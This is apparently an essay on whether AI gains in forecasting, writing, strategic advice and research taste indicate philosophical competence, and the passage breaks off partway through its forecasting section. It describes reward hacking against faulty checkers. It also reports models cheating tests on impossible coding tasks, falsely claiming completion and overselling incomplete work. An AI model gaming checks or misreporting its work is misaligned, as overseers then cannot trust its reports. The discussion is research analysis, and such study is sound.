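# AI progress in forecasting, literary writing, strategic advice and research taste as evidence about philosophy

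## What counts as slow feedback, and how a lag can be measured

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. Developers then train them further on particular kinds of tasks, and since about 2024 the most visible gains have come in mathematics and programming. Both are verifiable domains, meaning fields where someone can check a proposed answer quickly, reliably and with little effort. A program can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests.

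Much valuable intellectual work has no such check. In these judgment-heavy domains, quality shows late, noisily or only through expert opinion. Researchers have studied four of them enough to allow a comparison with mathematics: forecasting (putting probabilities on future events), literary writing, strategic advice (recommending what a person, firm or government should do) and research taste (skill at judging which problems, ideas and methods are worth pursuing before the results are in). AI systems' progress in these four is some evidence about how they will do at philosophy, where neither experiment nor proof settles most questions. If good judgment comes with general capability, philosophical competence should too, but if judgment needs feedback, philosophy provides less of it than almost any other field.

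### Training on answers that a program can check

The usual explanation for the speed of mathematics and code is a training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the term, starts from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The newer method throws out the reward model and puts a checking program in its place. In its most common version, one round goes like this:

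1. The model takes a problem and writes several independent solutions.
2. A program pulls the final answer out of each solution and compares it with the key or, for code, runs the solution against a set of tests. A correct solution earns a reward of 1, a wrong one 0.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group: $A_i = \dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$.
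4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that solutions with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at a problem and four are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all sixteen fail or all sixteen succeed, there is no difference in reward to learn from. The method therefore needs many problems that the model can solve some of the time.

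*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) shows how much feedback the method takes. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 solutions apiece, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, so about 5.3 million solutions were checked without anyone having to grade them by hand. Over that run, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students.

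DeepSeek-R1-Zero remained weak at writing and at open-ended questions. For the finished model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward model for general tasks, trained on 66,000 preference judgments made by another of its language models. The company used this reward model only for the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, where a model finds outputs that score well without being good. The contrast between those 400 steps and the ten thousand steps of training with an answer key illustrates fairly directly why judgment-heavy domains might lag. But this is one laboratory's experience from January 2025, and developers have since extended reinforcement learning to medicine, science and open-ended writing by replacing the answer key with written marking criteria and LLM judges (language models that grade the output of other models).

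How well that extension works depends on what sort of mistakes the checker makes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the question. In mathematics, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but even there they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

Training survives a surprising amount of this. If $\rho^+$ is the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers and $\rho^-$ the rate at which it rejects right ones, random errors shrink the learning signal by a factor $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. A checker that errs a fifth of the time in each direction leaves $J = 0.6$, and the model mostly just learns more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems although the experimenters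 had flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. (Not every model is so robust. Llama-3.1-8B, of similar size, collapsed when they flipped 30%.)

Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. Experimenters rigged one checker to give full marks to wrong answers containing the word "python", and the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the unrigged checker. In another study, an LLM judge tended to reward phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". A panel of judges offers less protection than its size suggests, because the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that their combined votes provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

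### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the success of checkable training into a general claim, which he calls verifier's law. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

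- *Objective truth:* everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- *Speed:* checking one solution takes seconds.
- *Scale:* many solutions can go through the check at once.
- *Low noise:* the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- *Continuous reward:* it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

Wei's main reason is that a network learns most when it can take many steps and each step provides a lot of signal. He adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Reading unfamiliar code for mistakes is tedious, but with a thorough set of tests, checking the next thousand programs takes almost no effort.

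As evidence, Wei points out that almost all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI systems have solved most of them. But these benchmarks are a selected sample, as Wei partly concedes when he remarks that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The record supports the claim that AI systems master checkable tasks quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that they master other tasks slowly, because few people were measuring progress on those. The law is also about training on the task itself, so it doesn't rule out transfer, where practice on one task improves performance on another.

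*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the older method, cautions that even where a checker exists, verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. A program can pass every test and still be unreadable, and a correct theorem may interest no one.

### Four ways a task can be hard to check

"Hard to check" covers several quite different situations, and they differ in how much a developer can do about them.

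Sometimes the outcome is delayed. Wei's example is a novel diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a second to propose and years to test. A forecast about next year's election is in the same position. But truth does arrive in the end, so developers can work with the past. In backtesting they ask a model about events that have already resolved while withholding all later information, and they get in an afternoon the feedback that would otherwise take a year. (Keeping the later information out is harder than it sounds.)

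Sometimes checking takes a lot of time or money. A researcher can test an idea by running the experiment, and a reader can check an essay by looking up each of its claims, though that may take longer than writing the essay did. This mainly limits how many training examples a developer can collect, and those examples can still be good.

In other cases experts disagree. Two experienced editors may differ about whether a short story is any good, and no later event will show which of them was right. Tom Cunningham's *LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes properties whose ground truth is human judgment, which are easy to verify, from those whose ground truth is out in the world, which are hard to verify. This distinction does not follow the ordering by delay. It implies that literature should be easier to train on than forecasting, because readers can judge a story now, while a forecast has to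 wait for the outcome. That seems right for ordinary readers' preferences, which a developer can collect by the million, but less clearly right for literary quality, if that means what a few practised readers see and most people miss.

Finally, some questions never produce an outcome to check answers against. No event will show whether a moral theory is correct, for example, however long we wait or however much we spend. Even if experts came to agree, they might all be making the same mistake.

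Most domains have more than one of these difficulties. The table roughly classifies each domain, though strategic advice and research taste vary a lot from case to case.

| Domain | Delay | Noise | Source of feedback | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Seconds to hours | Very low | Answer key, proof checker or trained markers | Little |
| Forecasting | Days to years | High on one question, low over hundreds | The event itself | Delay |
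| Literary writing | Minutes for one reader's verdict, decades for a reputation | High | Readers, editors, prize juries | Expert disagreement |
| Strategic advice | Months to years | Very high, since luck intervenes and nobody sees the option not taken | Results, and the opinion of other advisers | Delay and noise together |
| Research taste | Weeks to years | High, since a good idea can fail through poor execution | Experiments, and the judgment of peers | Expense and delay |
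| Philosophy | Usually no outcome at all | Persistent disagreement | The arguments of other philosophers | No outcome |

### What people need in order to learn judgment

Psychologists studying people arrived at a similar set of conditions decades earlier, from two research traditions that seemed to contradict each other. Over their careers, Gary Klein had documented experts with remarkably good intuitions, such as neonatal nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, and Daniel Kahneman had documented confident professionals who were wrong. The two expected to disagree when they wrote a joint paper in 2009, but they mostly agreed.

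Kahneman and Klein conclude in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that reliable intuition requires an environment with valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well, but picking individual stocks does not. In their handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus in the field that expertise in decisions exists, but only under conditions one can specify.

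Kahneman and Klein cite suggestive lists from an earlier review by James Shanteau. He found real expertise in professions including mathematicians, physicists, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges, while experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Some professions appear on both lists because skill belongs to particular tasks more than to whole occupations. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein also hold that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy, because it often reflects how well the available information fits together rather than how good it is.

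Robin Hogarth called the two sorts of environment kind and wicked. His standard example of a wicked one is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before any symptoms showed. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was infecting people. His feedback was prompt and plentiful, but it led him to believe that he could detect typhoid early.

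*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting where a person learns with the setting where the person applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match or differ only through random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have done, and a journalist who studies only successful companies cannot tell what made them succeed. Strategic advice looks wicked for the same reason, since much of the writing on strategy is about winners.

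Kahneman and Klein's work closely parallels the results on faulty checkers. In people as in models, random errors in feedback slow learning, while systematic errors teach the learner something false. A judgment-heavy domain with noisy but unbiased feedback, such as forecasting, may therefore be better for learning than one with quick but flattering feedback. The parallel is limited because Kahneman and Klein were writing about fast human intuition, whereas a language model can reason at length and has read the records of far more cases than any one professional will see.

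### Scoring a forecast

Of the four domains, forecasting has the cleanest measure of quality. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

In the formula, $p_i$ is the stated probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

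Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If events of some kind happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 0.8 will average $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$, while one who rounds up to certainty or hedges down to 0.6 will average 0.20.

But 0.16 is the best anyone can do on those questions without further information. The best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are, so a score of 0.10 on easy questions may reflect less skill than 0.20 on hard ones. Scores from small samples are also noisy. For the honest forecaster above, chance moves the average over 100 independent questions by about 0.024 in either direction, which may equal or exceed the gap between two good forecasters. ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares language models with people, removes some of this noise by comparing forecasters on the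 same questions.

### Three meanings of "lag"

A claim that AI lags in some domain could be about distance, speed or dates, and the three can come apart.

*Distance from the best humans* is the gap between the best AI system and the best people on a given task and date. It is the most natural measure, but the best people are much more skilled in some domains than in others. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgments with simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. The formulas did better largely because they were consistent, in environments where human skill was low. Matching human experts in such a domain is a low standard for an AI system, since formulas with no wisdom can meet it.

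*Rate of improvement* is how much performance rises per year across successive models. A domain can be far behind mathematics and still improve as fast. People often judge hard-to-check work as simply useful or useless, which hides improvement in work that isn't yet useful. The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, on the forum LessWrong, tested 12 models from a three-year span on one research-reproduction task. The ability seemed to appear suddenly, but finer scoring of the attempts showed a steady trend. This result from one task shows that coarse scoring can hide steady progress, but not how often it does.

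*Months between parities* is the time from when AI systems matched strong humans in a verifiable domain to when they matched them in the domain in question. Mathematics offers two possible starting dates.

In July 2025 AI systems produced gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Olympiad answers are written proofs, which can't be marked with an answer key alone. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points out that the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for the human contestants, using a marking practice refined over decades. Even in mathematics, a verifiable domain, this landmark result depended on trained human judgment, though of an unusually settled kind.

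The other candidate is the point at which AI systems had nearly exhausted the standard tests. Those tests use text-only problems that have easily graded answers and that an expert can work through in several hours. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds such tests, judged this kind of test obsolete in mathematics, science and coding. One of its replacements is a set of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can evaluate. This date is less precise than the Olympiad's, because Epoch AI made its judgement in May 2026 but the models may have reached that level earlier.

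The size of a lag depends heavily on the landmark it is measured from. If a domain reached human parity in January 2026, it would be six months behind the Olympiad result but four months ahead of Epoch AI's verdict on the standard tests. Neither number is wrong, so anyone who quotes a lag in months should name the landmark.

The scores can't be compared directly, because the scales have different zeros, ceilings and units. A mathematics score is the share of problems solved, so its ceiling is 100%, but the best possible Brier score depends on how unpredictable the world is. When readers choose between a human's story and a model's without knowing which is which, 50% means that the two are level, whereas 50% on a mathematics test may be far above or far below what a good mathematician could do. A gain of ten points therefore means something different on each of the three scales.

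Comparisons with people who did the same task under the same rules can be used across domains. Epoch AI suggests entering AI work into contests that humans already judge, and asks whether a system could win a short-story prize, publish a law review article or win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference. Such tests would be more convincing than most benchmarks, but they would be slow and each would give little more than a yes or a no, so a system could improve for years before the results showed it.

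## Three views on whether judgment comes with general capability

An AI system could match the best people at physics and programming and still be a poor philosopher. How likely that is depends on where good judgment comes from, and people disagree about that. Some expect judgment to come with general capability. Others think AI improves most where feedback is available, which would leave philosophy behind unless someone made a special effort. It's also possible that AI performance in forecasting, literary writing, strategic advice and research taste is a poor guide to its performance in philosophy.

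### Judgment comes along

A pseudonymous philosophy blogger has made the most direct argument for optimism. Bentham’s Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), reasons from human evolution, roughly as follows:

1. People know many things that nobody can check, including the answers to some difficult philosophical questions.
2. Evolution never selected for true philosophical beliefs. It selected for reproduction, and general reasoning helped with that.
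3. So a process that selects for general reasoning can produce philosophical ability as a by-product.
4. AI training will produce reasoning of the same general sort, and developers will aim at clear thinking more directly than evolution did. *(Critics reject this premise.)*
5. So sufficiently capable AI systems will probably be good at philosophy.

The examples behind the first premise vary a lot in strength. Bentham's Bulldog points out that we know stars still exist after they recede beyond the observable universe. But we believe this because physicists tested their theories thoroughly on the stars they can see, so the example mostly shows that we can extend a well-tested theory to cases we can't observe. Two philosophical examples fit the argument better. Bentham's Bulldog says philosophers now know that logical positivism (the doctrine that a statement is meaningful only if someone could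 verify it or it is true by definition) is false, and that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, is the wrong moral theory. Both examples involve rejecting a theory, which is usually easier than establishing the right one. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability and memory loss that still divides philosophers, which suggests that there are few agreed examples.

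One might object that people have insight into ethics only because moral facts are facts about people, such as what they would value after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this can't explain knowledge of other unverifiable matters, such as the nature of time. And if the objection were right, ethics would become easier for AI systems, since one could in principle check what people would value under given conditions.

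The fourth premise is harder to defend. Careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs consistent with each other, so a system that started from the wrong beliefs would still be wrong. Human starting points might also depend on something AI systems lack. Perhaps nobody can see why pain is bad without having felt any. Bentham's Bulldog raises both worries and answers the second by noting that models trained on human writing pick up human intuitions, and that current ones already agree that pointless agony is bad. If consciousness turned out to be necessary, developers could try to build conscious systems. Training on human writing is a good reason to expect AI systems to reproduce the moral judgments of thoughtful people, but a weaker reason to expect them to correct those judgments.

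We also can't use the analogy to predict when AI systems will become good at philosophy. People with modern brains hunted and made tools for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote philosophy down, and philosophers still disagree about most of the central questions. An AI system that followed this pattern would be excellent at engineering for quite a while before it was more than mediocre at philosophy. But Bentham's Bulldog expects that philosophy could advance faster than fields that have to wait for laboratory results, because it needs few physical experiments.

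Bentham's Bulldog is unsure whether general superintelligence would bring great philosophical ability by default. They put the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and think that systems that failed would probably still get closer than people do. They place current models between most undergraduates and doctoral students in philosophy.

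Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is more confident about the eventual outcome. Carlsmith is a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, but he writes here only for himself. He distinguishes AI systems' ability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection from their disposition to do only that kind. Developers would need both. He thinks the ability will probably arrive "by default, eventually", and he worries more about the disposition.

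Carlsmith's reason for expecting AI systems to become good at philosophy is close to a matter of definition, since a system that is better than people at everything is better than people at philosophy. This is true but, as he acknowledges, it doesn't establish the order in which abilities arrive. If people need philosophically able systems early, for instance to help make later and more powerful systems safe, then how much developers invest in teaching philosophy may matter a lot. He adds that the skill may be finicky to develop while systems still need specialised data for each new ability. Someone could therefore accept everything Carlsmith says about capability and still expect philosophy to trail mathematics by years.

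### Selecting ways of reasoning by their record

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested finding out which ways of reasoning do best on questions with known answers, then using them on questions whose answers aren't known. He builds on constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of writing principles in ordinary language and having a model judge which answers follow them. Shulman's principles would be rules of good reasoning, which might include stating a hypothesis before looking at the data and asking whether an argument would still seem convincing if it favoured the other political side.

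Developers would run AI systems under different sets of rules and score them on questions whose answers people already know. They would keep the set that did best, as long as it was small and simple, since a huge set of rules could contain the answers. Next they would train a system to get falsehoods past the rules, and strengthen the rules until the system failed. Then they would apply the rules to the hardest topics, including philosophy.

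Shulman's best evidence is that simple procedural rules have already made science more reliable. He told 80,000 Hours that something like half of studies in prestigious journals replicate. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, in which they accept or reject a study before anyone has seen the results, and those studies replicate about as often as their reported results imply. That is a large gain from one rule that takes no special insight into the subject to apply. It would be a little surprising if rules like this improved reasoning in every field where anyone can check but did nothing for ethics.

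Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising plan, and describes a version in which developers train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions". One system might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. Developers would see which system does best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask it about morality.

Critics reject the last step, because the right methods for checkable and uncheckable questions may differ. In physics, it may mostly be enough to prefer simple theories that fit the data, while getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Two AI systems might reason identically except in ethics, where one trusts judgments about particular cases and the other trusts general principles. They would give the same answers in mathematics, physics and forecasting, so their track records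 couldn't show which has the better approach to ethics. Selecting by track record improves only the habits of thought that affect checkable answers. Those habits matter, since an AI philosopher that was well calibrated and hard to flatter would be a great improvement on many human ones, but they don't settle how much an intuition should count for in ethics.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that this is about as close as we can get, and that if such a system failed, it is hard to see why we would trust any other. That seems like a good reason to try the method, but not to trust its answers. People could also examine the winning rules and ask whether they are plausible for ethics in particular, but then they would be using human philosophical judgment to decide what the test was supposed to decide.

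The proposal looks strongest where a dispute about values contains a hidden dispute about facts. Shulman mentions the old arguments for keeping women out of professions, which relied on false claims about what women wanted and how society would suffer. He also mentions the divine right of kings, which apologists supported by monarchs defended even though consistent reasoning would have undermined it. Better habits of reasoning could remove much of the disagreement in such cases without any method special to philosophy.

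Shulman also told 80,000 Hours that nearly every useful task involves predicting what will happen. An AI system that writes programs, for example, has to judge whether they will crash. He therefore expects much of the ability to forecast well to come from making AI systems more capable in general. Long-range forecasts are different because there are so few independent historical cases to test them on. Developers can't rerun the world economy millions of times, as they can a game of Go. Big events are also connected, so a system rewarded for "predicting" quantum mechanics has already been given a hint about nuclear weapons. In Shulman's view, training on past cases might teach a system to apply its existing intelligence to such questions, but wouldn't develop the basic ability. So even in forecasting, developers would have to extend their rules well beyond the range where they had tested them.

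### Progress follows feedback

Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, who also writes about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. When Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, interviewed him, one of the main topics was whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. The case for a lag, including a premise about incentives that goes beyond Dai's own argument, is:

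1. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where training supplies plentiful and trustworthy feedback.
2. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and nothing more trustworthy stands behind it.
3. Philosophy needs skills that training in mathematics and science won't supply. *(Critics reject this premise.)*
4. Developers have weaker incentives to improve philosophy than to improve code or science.
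5. So by default AI systems will become good at philosophy later than at mathematics and science.

Premise 1 is a cautious form of Jason Wei's verifier's law. Dai set out premise 2 in a reply to Carlsmith's essay, saying it was far from clear that existing or foreseeable methods could solve either half of the problem. The slowness matters because people have to write or grade every example. The missing ground truth is probably worse. A proof checker can correct a mathematician who marks a proof wrongly, and events can show that a forecaster was overconfident. But if a panel of philosophers shares a mistake, a model trained on their grades will learn it, and no later stage will expose it. The experiments with faulty checkers suggest that shared errors do much more damage than random disagreement between graders.

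Dai's reply to Carlsmith adds that human evaluation does not seem safe once a superhuman system is optimising for it, and that AI systems might look philosophically competent while missing important parts of what human philosophers do. He also points out that philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition, that many of them must be wrong. Anyone who trains a model on human philosophy therefore trains it on many errors without knowing which they are. The disagreement also weakens the evolution argument, because the more philosophers disagree, the less truth human philosophical ability can have found.

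Bentham's Bulldog proposes a partial solution to the shortage of good feedback. People can often recognise philosophy that is better than any they could write. Human philosophers could therefore grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, without rewarding agreement, until the systems were somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. Developers could build several such series of systems and trust the conclusions on which they converged.

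If each generation can recognise a better one, this process could make a lot of progress. But each generation would also learn to impress the one before it, which is the optimisation that worries Dai. Convergence between ladders would be weak evidence if they shared training data and blind spots. The overlapping errors of leading models in Gupta and Joshi's review give some reason to expect that they would.

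In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai gave a different reason to expect philosophy to be hard. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how much computation they require. Dai suggests doing something similar for human problems, by asking how long a person or a civilisation would need to solve them, or how many rounds of debate it would take. He thinks philosophy probably belongs in a high class however one measures it, because it resembles a debate that never ends. The claim that some conclusion has a good argument behind it has roughly this form:

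$$\exists a_1\ \forall a_2\ \exists a_3\ \forall a_4\ \ldots$$

In words, there is an argument $a_1$ such that every objection $a_2$ has a reply $a_3$, every objection $a_4$ to that reply can also be answered, and so on. A mathematician can stop at the first step, because other mathematicians can check a proof line by line. A philosopher who grades an AI system's essay sees perhaps two or three steps, and may reward an argument that a later objection would refute.

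But board games have the same structure. A good move in Go leaves a good reply to whatever the opponent does next, and AI systems mastered Go by playing millions of games against themselves. This worked because every game ends and the rules determine who won. So philosophy is unusual more because its debates have no final position to score than because they go on for many rounds.

### Similar skills and strong incentives

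The two camps disagree most clearly over premise 3. Dai accepts it because he thinks people have a fairly explicit understanding of how mathematics and science work. Mathematics has axiomatic set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, a formal ideal of prediction that favours hypotheses a short computer program can express. These are far from complete, but nobody has anything comparable for philosophy. The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science. Like mathematics, it isn't a natural science, but he thinks its methods aren't starkly different from those of other sciences. If Williamson is right, the methods that automate science should also work for much of philosophy.

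The lack of a formal theory may matter less for language models than it seems, since they learned to write fluently from examples even though nobody has a formal theory of good prose. One critic of premise 3 suggested to Dai that a common factor of intelligence and careful thinking probably underlies skill in both science and philosophy. Dai answers that cryptography is full of intelligent, careful people, most of whom are not particularly good philosophers. This is only his impression, and cryptographers' lack of interest or practice in philosophy could explain much of it. But if he is right, people can have general ability without philosophical ability.

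The expected lag then depends on how similar the required skills are and how strong the incentives are. If philosophy uses much the same skills as science, developers who care only about science will produce good AI philosophers by accident, and incentives will hardly matter. If the skills differ, somebody has to fund philosophy separately, and the returns on that are much less obvious than the returns on better code. Funding could still come indirectly if some philosophical confusion began to slow science or technology.

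Even a small difference in pace adds up during rapid progress. Suppose that scientific ability, measured in invented units, doubled every four months and philosophical ability every five. Science would be ahead by a factor of two after 20 months and by a factor of four after 40. Someone who leans towards Williamson's view could therefore still worry about a gap between the two.

The incentives also make it harder to draw lessons from the other domains. Traders will pay for accurate forecasts, companies will pay for strategic advice, and research taste is valuable to AI developers. AI systems might become good at these things because somebody paid to train them, and their progress would be good news for philosophy only if it happened because the skills resemble those of mathematics.

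### Tasks that people cannot supervise well

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a more precise account of which tasks should cause trouble. Its subject is alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and on which experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack such criteria. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can't state exact rules for identifying a bus in a photograph, but they rarely get it wrong. Trouble comes with what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

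Bowkis and colleagues class writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise, and steering a body of research as hard to supervise. Steering research includes judging whether a line of research is worth pursuing, which is much of what research taste means. Philosophy seems to fit their definition of hard to supervise at least as well. On this account, it is a mistake to treat everything outside mathematics and code as one category, and success in writing is weak evidence about research taste.

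When people can't supervise a task well, training a system on their approval leaves it unskilled and also concentrates its remaining errors where people are least likely to find them, because the mistakes reviewers notice become rarer while those they miss survive. Science has often recovered from poor judgment because later experiments exposed it. For example, physicists gave up the aether, the medium they thought carried light waves, after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues note that this correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. It probably works even less well in philosophy.

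Their evidence from current models is more limited. They report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. They also cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that AI systems oversell incomplete work. These results, from spring 2026, show that models sometimes imitate success instead of admitting failure. But the percentages come from coding, where testers could catch the cheating, so they don't show that judgment has fallen behind.

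Some people expect that if models are trained on an ever wider range of checkable tasks, their ability will eventually transfer to everything else, and they cite how well models already write. Bowkis and colleagues think models write well because developers trained them on human feedback about similar writing. They conclude that training on checkable tasks is unlikely to be enough for tasks that people supervise badly. Their explanation is reasonable, but they offer no experiment that separates the effects of feedback from those of transfer. They also point out that directly measuring whether an ability has transferred to a task requires some way of judging performance on that task. Transfer to philosophy is therefore hard to demonstrate and nearly as hard to rule out.

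### A poor guide to philosophy

The four domains might tell us very little about philosophy either way. Events eventually test forecasts and plans, experiments test research ideas, and readers respond to stories, so AI systems could succeed in all four by learning from feedback that philosophy never provides. Carlsmith draws the same contrast for some of them. AI systems could also fail in these domains for reasons that have no counterpart in philosophy, such as not knowing what a company's managers discussed last week. If the domains share nothing else with philosophy that is important enough to support a prediction, neither success nor failure in them should change anyone's mind about philosophy much. Critics reply that they do share something important enough. Carlsmith lists the calibration of good forecasters, the creativity of good scientists and the sensitivity to language of good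 writers among the abilities that philosophy draws on. If he is right, the four domains require some of the same abilities as philosophy, and whether AI systems acquire them is evidence about philosophy even though the feedback differs.

### What each view predicts

None of these authors makes predictions for all four domains, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments. The view that judgment comes with general capability can't be tested without a time limit, because any present failure is consistent with judgment improving eventually. A fair version is that each generation of models that improves substantially at mathematics and code should also get closer to strong humans in the four domains, whether or not developers trained it on them.

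High scores alone don't show whether judgment comes with general capability or progress follows feedback. Either view gives reason to expect good AI forecasters, for example, because forecasting draws on general reasoning and also has thousands of resolved questions to train on. How the improvement came about is more informative. The first view is favoured if a general model forecasts well with no forecasting practice or needs only a better prompt, and the second if it improves only after training on resolved questions.

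The order in which the four domains improve is also evidence about which view is right. If progress depends on feedback, forecasting and popular writing should be well ahead, and strategic advice should come last because its feedback is late and noisy. Research taste might do better than Bowkis and colleagues' category suggests, since developers can test a model on finished projects whose results appeared after its training data ends. If judgment comes with general capability, the four domains should improve more or less together.

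| Domain | If judgment comes along | If progress follows feedback | If the domain says little about philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | General models approach skilled forecasters as they improve at other reasoning, with little special training | Rapid gains on short questions with many past examples, and much slower gains on rare or distant events | Any result is possible, and success may only reflect the supply of resolved questions |
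| Literary writing | Expert readers see steady improvement as models become more capable | Ordinary readers are satisfied early, while experts keep finding faults that popular preference doesn't punish | Any result is possible, since pleasing readers is a different aim from finding truth |
| Strategic advice | Advice improves along with forecasting and general reasoning, and the results of following it improve too | Plans become more persuasive faster than they become more successful | Any result is possible, and failure may only reflect missing local information |
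| Research taste | Models choose good problems soon after they can carry out the research | Models carry out research well before they choose it well, with the best choices where experiments are quick and cheap | Any result is possible, since experiments can correct bad choices in science but not in philosophy |

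## Forecasting: whether AI systems have caught up with skilled humans

In the main live comparisons, skilled human forecasters were well ahead of AI systems through 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the best systems roughly caught up on questions that resolve within a few months. It is much less clear whether they have caught up on harder kinds of question, or how much of their success comes from good judgment.

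Most of the evidence comes from two organisations. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives the same questions to AI bots and to its Pro Forecasters, who are among the most accurate people on the site. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. In both tests, the forecasts are submitted before anyone knows the answers.

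### From clear defeat to a near tie

Metaculus combines the forecasts of its best bots and scores the result against the combined forecast of the Pros. On a yes-or-no question the score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability the team gave to what actually happened. Zero means the teams did equally well. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. The table shows the average scores for the first four tournaments, as listed by Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, along with the intervals Metaculus calculated at the time.

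| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The Pros' lead in late 2024 could have been luck, since its interval includes zero, but they clearly won the other three tournaments. The bots made no visible progress against them over the year, although the intervals are too wide to rule out some progress.

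ForecastBench did show progress. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and newer AI systems have answered different ones, so the Institute adjusts everyone's scores for how hard the questions were.

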